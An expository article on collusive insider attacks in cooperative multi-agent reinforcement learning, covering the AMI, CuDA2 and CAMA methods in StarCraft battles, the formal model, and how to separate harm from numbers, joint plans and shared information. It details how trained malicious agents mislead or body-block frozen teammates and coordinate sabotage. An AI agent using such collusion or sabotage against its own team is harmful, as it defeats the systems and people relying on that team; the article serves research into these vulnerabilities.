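# Collusive attacks by several malicious agents inside cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning teams

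## Teams that learn to cooperate, and malicious members inside them

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (c-MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn, by trial and error, to maximise one shared reward. An agent is a program that receives observations, chooses actions and adjusts its later choices according to the resulting rewards. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists applications that include cooperative games, traffic signals, resource allocation in distributed systems and the control of robot swarms. The standard methods assume that every member works towards the shared reward. Research on collusive attacks examines what happens when two or more members do not.

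In *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage malicious agents can do inside a cooperative team. They started with a squad of eight simulated soldiers that had learned to beat eight identical opponents and won almost every battle. They then replaced two, three or four of the soldiers with agents that had been rewarded in training for making the squad lose. These agents obeyed the same rules as their teammates and had no access to their teammates' code or sensors. The experiments also tested whether the malicious agents did more damage if they trained together, or if they told each other what they saw during the battle.

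A malicious member, or insider, is an agent that belongs to a team but acts to lower the team's reward. Two or more insiders collude when they pursue the same harmful goal by following a common plan, sharing information, or both. Two insiders may do more harm than one even if they never coordinate, so measuring collusion requires first separating out the harm that comes only from having more insiders.

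### The formal model of a team

Researchers usually describe a cooperative team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, give the standard definition. At each time step the environment is in some state, which contains everything that bears on what can happen next. No agent sees the whole state. Each receives a local observation, for instance whatever lies within a certain distance of it, and picks an action by its policy, the rule that leads from what the agent has observed so far to a choice (or to a probability for each choice). The actions of all the agents together form the joint action. State and joint action fix the probabilities of the next state, and they also fix a single number, the reward, which goes to the team as a whole. The team's score is its expected discounted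 return:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\right]$$

Here J is the score, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the shared rewards at successive time steps, up to the last step, T. Each reward depends on the state at that step and on the joint action, so J depends on the policies of all the agents. E is an average over the randomness in the environment and in the policies. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the value in Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

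Niu and colleagues use the same formula to measure harm. They take the team's return when all members follow their normal policies, subtract its return when the insiders follow harmful ones, and call the difference disruptiveness. Because the whole team shares the reward, a low return does not indicate which member caused it. This long-standing difficulty in training, known as the credit assignment problem, also makes malicious members harder to identify.

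Learning in such a setting is hard partly because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In an eight-against-eight battle, a living soldier has at most thirteen options: stop, move in one of four directions, or fire at one of eight enemies. Eight soldiers therefore have up to 13⁸ joint actions, roughly 816 million. The usual solution is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use the full state and every agent's history of observations and actions, but once the team is in operation, each agent must act on its own history alone.

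Two algorithms of this kind, QMIX and MAPPO, recur in the experiments on attacks. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first, in which each agent has a network that estimates the value of its own actions. During training, a second "mixing" network uses the full state to combine these estimates into one value for the team. The mixing weights are never negative, so a rise in one agent's estimate cannot lower the team's, and if each agent takes its own highest-valued action, together they take the joint action with the highest estimated team value. MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the agents' policies directly, in small steps, and uses a central value function to measure whether results were better or worse than expected. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) explains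 that this function takes in global information but is used only in training, so the trained agents can run without it.

Yu and colleagues let interchangeable agents share one set of network parameters, which speeds up learning. This sharing also benefits an attacker, because a situation that confuses one loyal agent will probably confuse the others. Niu and colleagues train their loyal agents with MAPPO and shared parameters, then freeze the policies, so the agents still respond to what they observe but cannot adapt to an attack. Li and colleagues also assume that the team they attack has frozen policies. This assumption fits many deployed systems, but it favours the attacker, who can practise against policies that do not change.

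### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

Much of the evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark that Samvelyan and colleagues built on the strategy game StarCraft II. It leaves out the game's economy and base-building and keeps only small battles. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted AI controls the other side. A unit observes everything within a radius of nine but can shoot only within a radius of six, so it often has to move towards an enemy before firing. It receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each unit in view, and for allies also the last action. By default, the team earns reward for damage dealt and enemies killed, plus a bonus for victory. A battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

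These rules limit what a malicious unit can do. The attack command accepts only enemies as targets, so the unit cannot shoot its teammates, but it can hold its fire, walk away, or draw the enemy in at a bad moment. It can also influence its teammates through what they observe. Its position and last action are among the inputs to the networks of every loyal unit nearby, and a well-chosen move may push those networks towards a poor decision. Samvelyan and colleagues also point out that an agent cannot distinguish a distant teammate from a dead one, so a malicious unit that moves out of sight may as well be dead as far as its teammates can tell.

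The battle maps are named after the armies on them, in abbreviated form. On 8m, each side has eight Marines, the basic infantry. On MMM, each side has seven Marines, two Marauders and one Medivac. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) describes the Marauder as a bulkier unit that attacks only ground targets and the Medivac as a flying healer. On 1c3s5z, each side has one Colossus (a large war machine), three Stalkers (ranged fighters) and five Zealots (hand-to-hand fighters). The time limits below come from a documentation page, D4MARL's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*. The win rates come from Yu and colleagues, who report medians over six training runs with no attacker present. They tested two variants of MAPPO, which differ in the inputs to the central value function.

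| Map | Agents in the team | Time limit (steps) | MAPPO win rate, two variants (%) | QMIX win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 8 | 120 | 100.0 and 100.0 | 97.7 |
| MMM | 10 | 150 | 96.9 and 93.8 | 95.3 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 180 | 100.0 and 96.9 | 96.1 |

On all three maps the armies are equal and a competent team nearly always wins. If such a team begins to lose after two of its members change sides, the difficulty of the map is not a plausible explanation. Niu and colleagues call their test platform "SMAC II" but cite the 2019 benchmark, not *SMACv2*, which is a different suite from 2022.

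### What an attacker may alter

Attacks on cooperative teams differ in what the attacker needs access to. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) study attacks on observations, in which the attacker adds small errors to what the agents receive. They illustrate the danger with focus fire, a basic SMAC tactic in which the whole team shoots at the weakest enemy until it dies. If slight distortions make each agent identify a different enemy as the weakest, the team's fire scatters, although every agent still does its best given what it observes. In an attack on actions, the agent chooses properly, but the attacker substitutes another action before the chosen one takes effect. Attacks on messages send misleading signals to agents that communicate with one another. Li and colleagues observe that these do not work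 on teams without a communication channel, which many mainstream algorithms lack. SMAC also gives its units no explicit way to communicate after training.

Those attacks can all be made on a team that has already been trained, while attacks on training data happen earlier. Li and colleagues divide the latter into poisoning, which makes the trained agents perform badly, and backdoors, which make them take an action the attacker has chosen when a certain trigger appears. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models poisoning with an attacker who sits between the agents and the environment and can change an agent's action, its reward, or both. Without information about the changes, the agent learns as if the reward and state it observes resulted from the action it chose. The paper shows that changing only actions or only rewards has limits, then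 constructs a successful attack that combines the two.

In a policy-level attack, the attacker controls its own agent and acts only through that agent's legal actions, without touching other agents' inputs, outputs or code. The other agents follow their own rules correctly, but they go wrong because the attacker has arranged the situation they are responding to. The two-traitor squad is an example.

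Li and colleagues and Niu and colleagues both present policy-level attacks as the realistic alternative to attacks on observations, which they say require control over the victim's sensors and "white-box" access to its network weights. Andam and colleagues weaken the objection about white-box access by showing that attacks on observations can be effective without any knowledge of the weights. One of their attacks needs only recorded observations, sometimes as few as 1,000 steps' worth, and another injects fixed patterns of noise without reading anything. But they still assume that the attacker can tamper with the observations, and do not try to explain how it gained that ability. A policy-level attacker only needs a place in the environment, which Li and colleagues suggest it could get by joining a distributed computing cluster as an ordinary worker, driving its own car among autonomous ones,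 or hijacking an existing agent.

A black-box policy-level attack can still require considerable resources. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the attacker cannot choose which agent it controls and does not know its victims' weights or rewards. While training its harmful policy, however, it can observe the full state and play against the frozen team in a simulator for as long as it needs. This training requires both the simulator and a working copy of the team. At deployment, the attacker has only local observations.

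The categories can also overlap, since one concerns the means of attack and another its timing. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an attacker that controls one of two agents and uses that agent's behaviour to corrupt what the other learns. This is a policy-level attack carried out during training, and it cannot be used against victims whose policies are frozen.

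Research on adversarial policies began with outside opponents in two-player zero-sum games, where a trained opponent could make a strong player behave irrationally. Niu and colleagues distinguish this from attacks by a member of the team, such as the single insider that Li and colleagues study. A team expects hostility from an opponent and has trained largely to cope with it. An insider fills a role that the rest of the team has learned to rely on, so it can do damage either by acting harmfully or by not doing its job.

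### Numbers, a common plan, shared information

A loyal member with a frozen policy responds in a fixed way to whatever it observes, so for the attackers it is part of the environment, like the terrain or the scripted enemy. The remaining agents are the insiders, who each have their own local observations and share one objective, an adversary reward that rises as they do more harm. Their problem is therefore also a Dec-POMDP. Because colluding insiders are themselves a cooperative team, whatever helps an honest team coordinate, above all joint training and communication, may help them too. Their combined harm has three possible sources.

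The effect of numbers is the extra harm from having more malicious members, even if they do not coordinate. To isolate it, an experimenter would train each insider separately, allow no communication, and vary only the number of insiders. Part of the harm arises because each insider takes the place of a loyal member. Yu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much being outnumbered hurts even a wholly loyal team. When eight Marines face nine instead of eight, the median win rate of QMIX falls from 97.7 to 92.2 per cent and that of the better MAPPO variant from 100 to 96.9. Five Marines against six win 75.8 per cent of battles under QMIX. Those teams had trained for the unequal fight, unlike a frozen team that suddenly loses two members. A useful control would replace the insiders with units that stand still, and count only the harm beyond that as sabotage.

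The effect of a common plan is the extra harm insiders do when they choose or train their behaviour jointly beforehand rather than separately. Comparing jointly trained insiders with separately trained ones isolates this effect if the number of insiders and their observations are held equal. This comparison is easy to get wrong because attackers can also use centralised training with decentralised execution. Insiders that act only on their own observations may still have trained together on a shared adversary reward. If so, they already have a common plan and are "independent" only during execution.

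The effect of shared information is the extra harm malicious members do when they also tell each other what they observe while acting. Measuring it requires comparing insiders that have this channel with insiders that don't. Both groups have to train jointly, in equal numbers and with networks of similar capacity, so that the channel is the only difference. Even then, insiders without the channel could in principle share a little information in SMAC, because a unit observes the last actions of allies in its view and two insiders that trained together could signal to each other by the way they move.

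A small invented game illustrates the distinctions precisely. Two insiders each see an independent random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each then chooses A or B. They do damage 1 if both choose A when the bits match or both choose B when the bits differ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that the insiders cannot share their bits. The first sees its own bit, say 0, and picks an action. If it picks A, damage is possible only when the other bit is also 0, and if it picks B, only when the other bit is 1. Each case has probability one half. The probability is also one half for either action if its own bit is 1, so no pair of rules can raise the expected damage above 0.5. Coin tosses do not help, even ones agreed on in advance, because the limit holds for every outcome of the toss. The insiders can reach 0.5 by agreeing beforehand that both will always choose A.

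If the two insiders tell each other their bits before they act, both know whether the bits match and can choose accordingly, so the damage is 1 every time, twice the limit without sharing. Both must share to get this gain. If only the first insider reports its bit, the second knows both bits, but the first still does not know whether they match. The argument of the previous paragraph then still applies to the first insider, and the limit stays at 0.5.

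The other two effects appear in the same game. A single insider does no damage, because damage requires at least two. Two insiders without a plan might each choose A or B by a private coin toss. Half of such pairs pick the same letter and average 0.5, while the other half pick different letters and achieve nothing, so the overall average is 0.25. Agreeing on a letter raises it to 0.5, but joint training will not necessarily lead the insiders to agree. Rashid and colleagues concede that QMIX cannot exactly represent a value function in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Without sharing, this game has such a value function, because A is useful only if the partner also plays A.

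However, sharing information does not help if each insider's damage depends only on its own bit. Suppose the rule were instead that an insider does 0.5 damage whenever it chooses A on seeing 0 or B on seeing 1, regardless of the other insider. Each insider would already know which action does damage, so one would do 0.5 and two would do 1, and a plan or a channel could not increase the damage.

| Expected damage | Damage depends on both bits | Damage depends on own bit only |
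|---|---|---|
| One insider | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two insiders, no plan | 0.25 | 1 |
| Two insiders, common plan | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two insiders, common plan and shared bits | 1 | 1 |

Two insiders that share everything do damage 1 in both games. In the first game, half of that damage comes from exchanging information, while in the second, all of it comes from the number of insiders. An experiment that reported only the bottom row would not show this difference.

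Niu and colleagues prove that if insiders can pool their observations, the greatest damage they can achieve is at least as large as without pooling, because an insider can always ignore what it hears. The gain may be zero, and the theorem concerns the best possible policies, which training may not find. The value of a communication channel in a given battle depends on whether one insider observes something the other does not, and whether the other would act differently if it knew. Two Marines standing side by side on the 8m map observe nearly the same things, so they have little information to share. A Stalker at the rear and a Zealot at the front of a 1c3s5z army might have more.

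## One malicious member: the Adversarial Minority Influence attack

A single malicious agent has no one to share plans or information with, so it does its harm without collusion. The best-known attack of this kind is Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), which Li and colleagues first posted in 2023. Later work, such as *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still uses it as a reference point. The name comes from social psychology, where "minority influence" means a small group's power to persuade a majority. In AMI, the minority is one agent that learns to lead its loyal teammates into a joint failure.

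### Adversarial policies in two-player games

AMI builds on adversarial policies, which *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated with simulated robots in two-player games. In one game, a humanoid runner must reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker must stop it. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3 per cent as many training steps as the runner had needed. The new blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet it won 86 per cent of the games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker.

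Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have thrown the runner off. They tried one blocker that moved at random and another that did not move, and both won less than 1 per cent of the time. They then hid the blocker from the runner by fixing that part of the runner's input at a typical starting position. This "masked" runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99 per cent of games, but did worse than before against the normal blocker, which now won 78 per cent. So the adversarial blocker had been winning through what the runner observed, and hardly at all by getting in its way. Random and motionless opponents did much better in a penalty shoot-out, where they won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of games.

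Gleave and colleagues chose to study only zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They point out that in a collaborative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. It is sensible to rely on other drivers to stay in their lanes, but a malicious driver can still cause a crash. Similarly, a team's poor performance after one member turns against it does not by itself show that the loyal members learned badly.

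### How AMI measures and steers influence

Li and colleagues argue that attacks designed for two players do not address two difficulties that arise in teams. The first, which they call the influence problem, is that every agent influences every other. If the insider disturbs one victim, the victim's changed behaviour alters what the others observe, and their reactions in turn affect the insider. This makes it hard to learn which of the insider's moves had which effect. The second, the cooperation problem, is that disturbing a victim need not make the team fail. If one Marine briefly fires at the wrong enemy, its teammates may make up for it, so the attacker needs to cause mistakes that add up to a collective failure.

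Their answer to the influence problem starts from mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the insider's current action and Y a particular victim's next action. For a given state and given current actions of the loyal members,

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Here H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures how uncertain the victim's next action is, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the insider's action is known. Mutual information is symmetric, and Li and colleagues see this as its weakness for an attacker. Because the victims' policies are frozen and the insider's is not, the insider may raise the score most easily by adapting its own behaviour until it predicts what the victims were going to do anyway. The score can then be high even if the insider has no effect on the victims.

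The attack therefore drops the second term, called majority influence, and keeps the first, H(Y), as minority influence. Strictly speaking, H(Y) alone does not measure influence. Suppose a victim fires at each of two enemies half the time. H(Y) is then one bit, whether the insider's movements completely determine the victim's choice or the victim picks at random regardless of the insider. Mutual information would be one bit in the first case and zero in the second.

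Maximising H(Y) pushes the victim's choice towards a uniform distribution, with all actions equally likely. Li and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a chosen target action, so the insider earns a bonus when the victim is likely to take a specific, harmful action. To estimate that likelihood without access to the victims' weights, they train a separate network on observed play to predict each victim's next action. The bonus uses this prediction, averaged over the actions the insider's policy might have chosen.

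A second learning agent, which they call the targeted adversarial oracle, chooses the targets and so addresses the cooperation problem. The oracle sees the full state, proposes a target action for each victim at each step, and learns by trial and error which combinations of targets lead to high adversary reward. It never acts in the environment itself. It works only during training, by changing what the insider earns:

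$$r^{\text{AMI}}_t=r^{\text{adv}}_t+\lambda\sum_i d(p_i,g_i)$$

The first term is the ordinary adversary reward. In the second, pᵢ is the predicted distribution of victim i's next action, gᵢ is the oracle's target for that victim, and d is a score that rises as the two get closer. For the discrete actions of SMAC, d is minus the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a distribution that puts all the probability on the target. A victim with a 70 per cent chance of taking the target action contributes −0.6, and one that is certain to take a different action contributes −2. λ weights the bonus, and when it is zero the method reduces to that of Gleave and colleagues.

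### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested AMI in three settings: SMAC; Multi-Agent MuJoCo (MAMujoco), in which several agents together control a simulated robot's joints; and rendezvous, a gathering task they ran both in simulation and with ten physical e-puck2 robots in an indoor arena. All the victims were MAPPO teams with frozen policies, and the attacker always controlled the first agent.

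| Setting | Number of tasks | The team's goal | What raises the adversary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 6 | Defeat the enemy army | More allied losses, fewer enemy losses |
| MAMujoco | 6 | Move fast in a set direction | Lower speed in that direction |
| Rendezvous | 1 | Gather in one place | Greater distances between robots |

The experiments compared AMI with four other attacks: Gleave and colleagues' original method, two later refinements of it for two-player games, and an attack on teams' observations, adapted to control the malicious agent's actions. All the methods shared the same code and network structure, and each experiment used five random seeds. AMI achieved the highest adversary reward in 10 of the 12 simulated SMAC and MAMujoco tasks. Adversary reward ranks the attacks but does not translate directly into battles lost.

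Li and colleagues ran each attack ten times on the physical robots. AMI's average adversary reward was 5.43 higher than that of the next best method, and its advantage over every other method was statistically significant. Under the other attacks, the malicious robot moved away and the loyal ones gathered as usual, but under AMI, one loyal robot left the group and gathered with the malicious one.

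Li and colleagues looked more closely at a SMAC map on which ten Marines face eleven, and found two failures. In the first, the insider drew some of its teammates off course early in the battle, so the team split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. The enemy killed the first group and then concentrated its fire on the second. In the other, the loyal Marines shot at different enemies and killed few of them. The insider finally walked towards the enemy and died, which may have increased its reward, because the adversary reward counts allied losses.

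The oracle's targets fit this account. At the start it favoured northward moves for two victims while others headed straight east towards the enemy, and later it favoured different enemies for different victims. Its targets were more definite for victims that the insider could influence strongly. For a victim that hardly responded, the oracle spread its probability over several actions, as if any action other than the best one would do. The victims did not always take their target actions. One Marine went east when its target was to go west or stand still. These observations come from a visualisation of play on a single map, so they show how the attack can work but not how often it works that way.

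Li and colleagues also tested AMI with parts of the method removed, on one SMAC map and one MAMujoco task. Both the one-way measure and the targets increased the harm. When they put the majority-influence term back, AMI did worse on the MAMujoco task than the plain attack of Gleave and colleagues. Using full mutual information as the bonus also often did worse than using no bonus, and results worsened as its weight rose. The one-way measure therefore gave a better training signal than the symmetric one on these two tasks. Raising its weight, λ, did not always help, and Li and colleagues suggest that a large λ destabilises training and magnifies errors in the predictions of the victims' actions.

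### A malicious member is also a missing member

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that Li and colleagues do not establish whether AMI's victims fail because of the malicious member's influence or because losing an ally breaks their cooperation. They report that in their own experiments, making a single member act at random could sharply increase the team's failure rate, but they give no figures. The objection still holds, because Li and colleagues include no test in which the malicious member is replaced by an idle or random agent, or removed.

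The objection does not affect the ranking of the attacks. Every method in the comparison controlled the same agent, so every team lost the same member, and that loss cannot explain AMI's lead over the other methods. It remains unknown how much of the total harm losing that member would have caused on its own.

In the rendezvous task, we can roughly estimate how much of AMI's effect comes from the insider's absence alone. If the insider leaves and the other nine robots gather, 9 pairs of robots are far apart. If it takes one victim along, two robots stand apart from the other eight, and 16 pairs are far apart. If the reward adds up the distances between pairs and the two groups are equally far apart in both cases, the insider's absence would account for 9 of the 16 pairs, or slightly more than half of the effect.

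Lanchester's square law, a textbook model of ranged combat in which an army's strength is proportional to the square of its numbers, can give a similar estimate for the ten Marines against eleven. Nine loyal Marines who fight together against eleven equally good enemies lose and leave about six enemies alive (the square root of 121 − 81). If five arrive first and the other four come after they are dead, about nine enemies survive. Late arrival makes the defeat worse, but under this model the missing tenth Marine is already enough to turn a close battle into a clear defeat. The model ignores differences in skill, and real SMAC teams can beat larger armies by fighting more skilfully than the scripted enemy.

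Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking from outside the team. Their attackers are neutral units that do no direct damage, so the victims keep all their members. On the 8m map, trained neutral Marines cut the victims' win rate from 95 to 8 per cent, and on MMM from 96 per cent to zero. A SMAC team's win rate can evidently collapse even when none of its members has been taken over. That makes strong influence from an AMI insider more plausible, but it doesn't show how large that influence was in Li and colleagues' tests. The neutral units may also have lowered the win rate partly by physically blocking the victims.

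Putting an idle unit in the insider's place, with the trained team and the map unchanged, would divide the harm in two. With J for the team's return,

$$J_{\text{loyal}}-J_{\text{attack}}=(J_{\text{loyal}}-J_{\text{idle}})+(J_{\text{idle}}-J_{\text{attack}})$$

The first bracket is the harm from losing a working member, and the second is any harm beyond that. An idle unit is an imperfect stand-in for a missing one, since it can still absorb enemy fire and its teammates can still see it. The test is therefore worth repeating with the unit removed, and again with a unit that acts at random. If all three versions gave similar returns, the split between the two brackets would depend little on the choice of stand-in.

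The insider could still cause harm beyond the loss in two ways. It may mislead its teammates through what they observe, or it may lead the enemy to them or block their path. Gleave and colleagues' masking experiment would help to tell these apart, but loyal members need to see one another to cooperate, so masking would hurt the team even without a traitor. The experimenter would therefore have to mask the first agent both when it is loyal and when it is malicious, and check whether the gap in the team's performance between the two cases is smaller than without masking.

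In a follow-up from the same research group, *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a map on which four Marines face three, so one traitor leaves an even fight. They attacked through each of the four Marines in turn, whereas the AMI tests had used only the first. An ordinary MAPPO team failed under attack, but a team trained to expect a possible traitor earned close to the highest reward available. Three loyal Marines could therefore win, so a simple shortage of firepower cannot explain the ordinary team's failure.

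Some battles also show the traitor influencing its teammates. In one, it moved down the map and drew two teammates after it, leaving a third alone against three enemies. In another, the traitor advanced and two half-healthy Marines retreated, as they might have done if an ally were coming to relieve them. Their retreat exposed a weaker teammate, whom the enemy then killed. But the ordinary team had never learned to fight with three, so it might also have failed if the fourth Marine had stood idle. The follow-up tests a member that acts at random, but only as another threat for the defence to withstand. It doesn't use that test to separate the harm caused by the traitor's influence from the harm of losing a fighter.

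### Several adversaries in the model, one in the tests

AMI's formal model covers collusion because Li and colleagues define a set of adversaries that share one reward, which is enough to represent a group of insiders with a common goal. However, the training method is for a single attacker. Every experiment has exactly one attacker, and the appendices report no test with a second. The follow-up also assumes one attacker per episode and describes control of several agents as a "straightforward" extension. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) limits its attack to one agent for stealth.

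Extending AMI to several insiders involves at least one choice that could change the results, which is whether the insiders share an oracle. Two insiders with separate oracles might pull the same victim in different directions, one north and the other back west. A shared oracle would give both the same targets during training, and so a common plan. Niu and colleagues later compared their own attack with AMI copied to two, three and four insiders, and how to interpret that comparison depends on how the copies trained.

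## One to three traitors added to a team: the CuDA2 experiments

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CuDA2* (Curiosity-Driven Adversarial Attack), tested teams with one, two or three malicious members, which they call traitors. They call the loyal members victims. They posted the work in June 2024, which matters for later claims to be the first of this kind. In the AMI tests, the attacker took over one of the team's own agents, whereas Chen and colleagues kept the whole original team and added the traitors to it. The "curiosity" is an extra reward that the traitors earn for driving their victims into unfamiliar positions.

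### The Traitor Markov Decision Process

An ordinary Markov decision process describes one decision-maker who sees the whole state, acts and receives a reward. Chen and colleagues' formal model, the Traitor Markov Decision Process, splits the acting in two. The victims follow a frozen policy, while the traitors follow a second one, π_T, which is still learning. If rₜ is the victims' reward at step t, the traitors' best policy is

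$$\pi_T^*=\arg\max_{\pi_T}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(-r_t)\right]$$

All the traitors receive the same reward, the negative of what the victims earn. Samvelyan and colleagues scale SMAC's rewards for damage, kills and victory so that a perfect battle earns a total of about 20. The traitors' total therefore lies between roughly −20 and 0, and they do best when the enemy takes no damage. Unlike an AMI insider, whose reward counted allied losses, a CuDA2 traitor gains nothing directly by dying.

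Chen and colleagues write both policies as functions of the full state, as if every agent saw the whole battlefield. This is a simplification, because the algorithms they use train agents to act on local observations.

A traitor cannot fire on a teammate, but it can obstruct its movement. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which presents a lightweight re-creation of the benchmark, explains that StarCraft II units step aside when they would block another unit. This makes "body-blocking" possible, which means restricting a unit's movement by standing in the right place. A traitor that walks into a line of Marines can therefore shift them. Because a Marine sees further than it can shoot, a small push may take its target out of range, or bring the Marine close to the enemy before its teammates are ready. The Marine's frozen policy must then choose an action from a position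 that rarely or never occurred in training.

### The reward for novelty

The negative reward alone gives the traitors little to learn from. It is zero until the shooting starts, whatever they do, and if the victims fight badly later, this is hard to trace back to an early collision. Chen and colleagues therefore add a reward for novelty, using a method from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). One neural network, the target, has random weights that never change. A second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output in the situations that come up during training. The predictor's error tends to be small in familiar situations and larger in new ones, so it can measure novelty. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the error on a given digit fell with more training examples of that digit.

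In CuDA2, the two networks receive only the victims' coordinates. Chen and colleagues leave out health and shields because these run down in every battle and would obscure differences in position. They first train the predictor on battles in which the traitors move at random, so the resulting jostling is already familiar when the traitors start to learn. The traitors then receive more reward for displacing the victims in ways that random movement seldom does, while the predictor continues to train.

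A bonus for novelty can distort what an agent learns. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, recall an agent that became "addicted" to watching a screen of random images, because its bonus favoured whatever it could not predict. A traitor might similarly learn to shuffle its victims about in harmless ways. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues use potential-based reward shaping. They assign each state s a number, its potential Φ(s), which here is the novelty of the victims' positions, and reward the traitors only for changes in it:

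$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

A traitor's extra reward is positive when the victims move from familiar to unfamiliar positions and negative when they move back. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential in one battle goes from 0.2 to 0.9, then to 0.4, and ends at 0. The extra rewards are 0.7, −0.5 and −0.4, which add up to −0.2. In a less eventful battle, the potential goes from 0.2 to 0.3, then to 0.1 and 0. The extra rewards are 0.1, −0.2 and −0.1, which also add up to −0.2. Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so when the potential ends at 0, the sum is the negative of the starting value. A plain novelty bonus would have totaled 1.3 in the first battle and 0.4 in the second.

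The terms cancel in the same way in the discounted sum, when γ is below 1. Since the traitors cannot affect where a battle starts, the extra rewards shift every policy's score by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. This requires the potential to be zero at the end, and Chen and colleagues set it to zero there. Otherwise, as Forbes and colleagues explain, the final value stays in the sum and an agent can raise its score by finishing in a novel state.

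The argument also works for several traitors, because they share one reward and the shift is equal for every combination of their policies. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) prove in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when players have different rewards. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Neither result ensures that training finds the most harmful combination. Two traitors may settle on behaviour that neither can improve alone, even though a more harmful joint plan exists.

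In practice the guarantee is weaker, because CuDA2's potential changes during training. The published algorithm updates the predictor after every step, so the novelty of a state can change slightly between the step that adds it and the step that subtracts it, and the two values may not cancel exactly. The traitors also learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps whose rewards come from older versions of the predictor. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines whether such guarantees survive replay buffers and other features of modern training, and considers it an open question how fast a reward can adapt before learning becomes unstable.

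### The teams and the comparisons

Chen and colleagues built two sets of maps. In one, six Marines and the traitors added to their team face six enemy Marines, and in the other, eight Marines and their added traitors face eight. Samvelyan and colleagues advise against editing SMAC's maps because it makes results incomparable, so the win rates here should not be compared with those from standard maps.

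| Traitors added | Share of the team with six victims | Share of the team with eight victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| 2 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 3 | 3 of 9 (33%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |

The victims first trained without traitors, using QMIX, MAPPO or VDN (value decomposition networks, a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' value estimates). The traitors then trained with the same algorithm as their victims. Chen and colleagues compared all three algorithms only with six victims and one traitor, and used QMIX in all other experiments.

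The CuDA2 paper tested four kinds of traitor and ran each set of experiments five times. One kind stood still, another acted at random, a third trained on the negative reward alone, and the CuDA2 traitors trained on the negative reward plus the reward for novelty.

### Results

Without traitors, the six-Marine teams won nearly 100 per cent of their battles under all three algorithms. Adding one CuDA2 traitor reduced the win rate more than adding one of any other kind. Chen and colleagues give the results as curves, which show win rates falling further with more traitors. CuDA2's advantage over training on the negative reward alone was clearer with two or three traitors than with one.

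In theory, traitors have the same best policy with or without the novelty reward. The gap between their results therefore indicates how far training on the negative reward alone fell short in the time available, about 2 million steps under QMIX. Longer training might narrow the gap.

With two or three traitors, but not with one, the teams with six victims suffered more than those with eight. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the traitors' larger share of the team, but they compare the two maps only at equal numbers of traitors. Comparing two traitors in a team of eight with three in a team of eleven would help to separate the effect of the traitors' share from that of their number, because the shares are similar (25 and 27 per cent). The reported count of allied deaths includes the traitors' own, so it depends partly on whether the traitors stay in the fight.

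In snapshots of battles with six victims and two traitors, traitors trained on the negative reward alone ran away. CuDA2 traitors collided with the victims at the start of each battle, then moved back and forth at the edge of the victims' field of view. Chen and colleagues suppose that the collisions broke up the formation and left the victims in situations they had never trained for, which let the enemy kill them one by one. The snapshots fit this explanation, but no experiment tests it separately.

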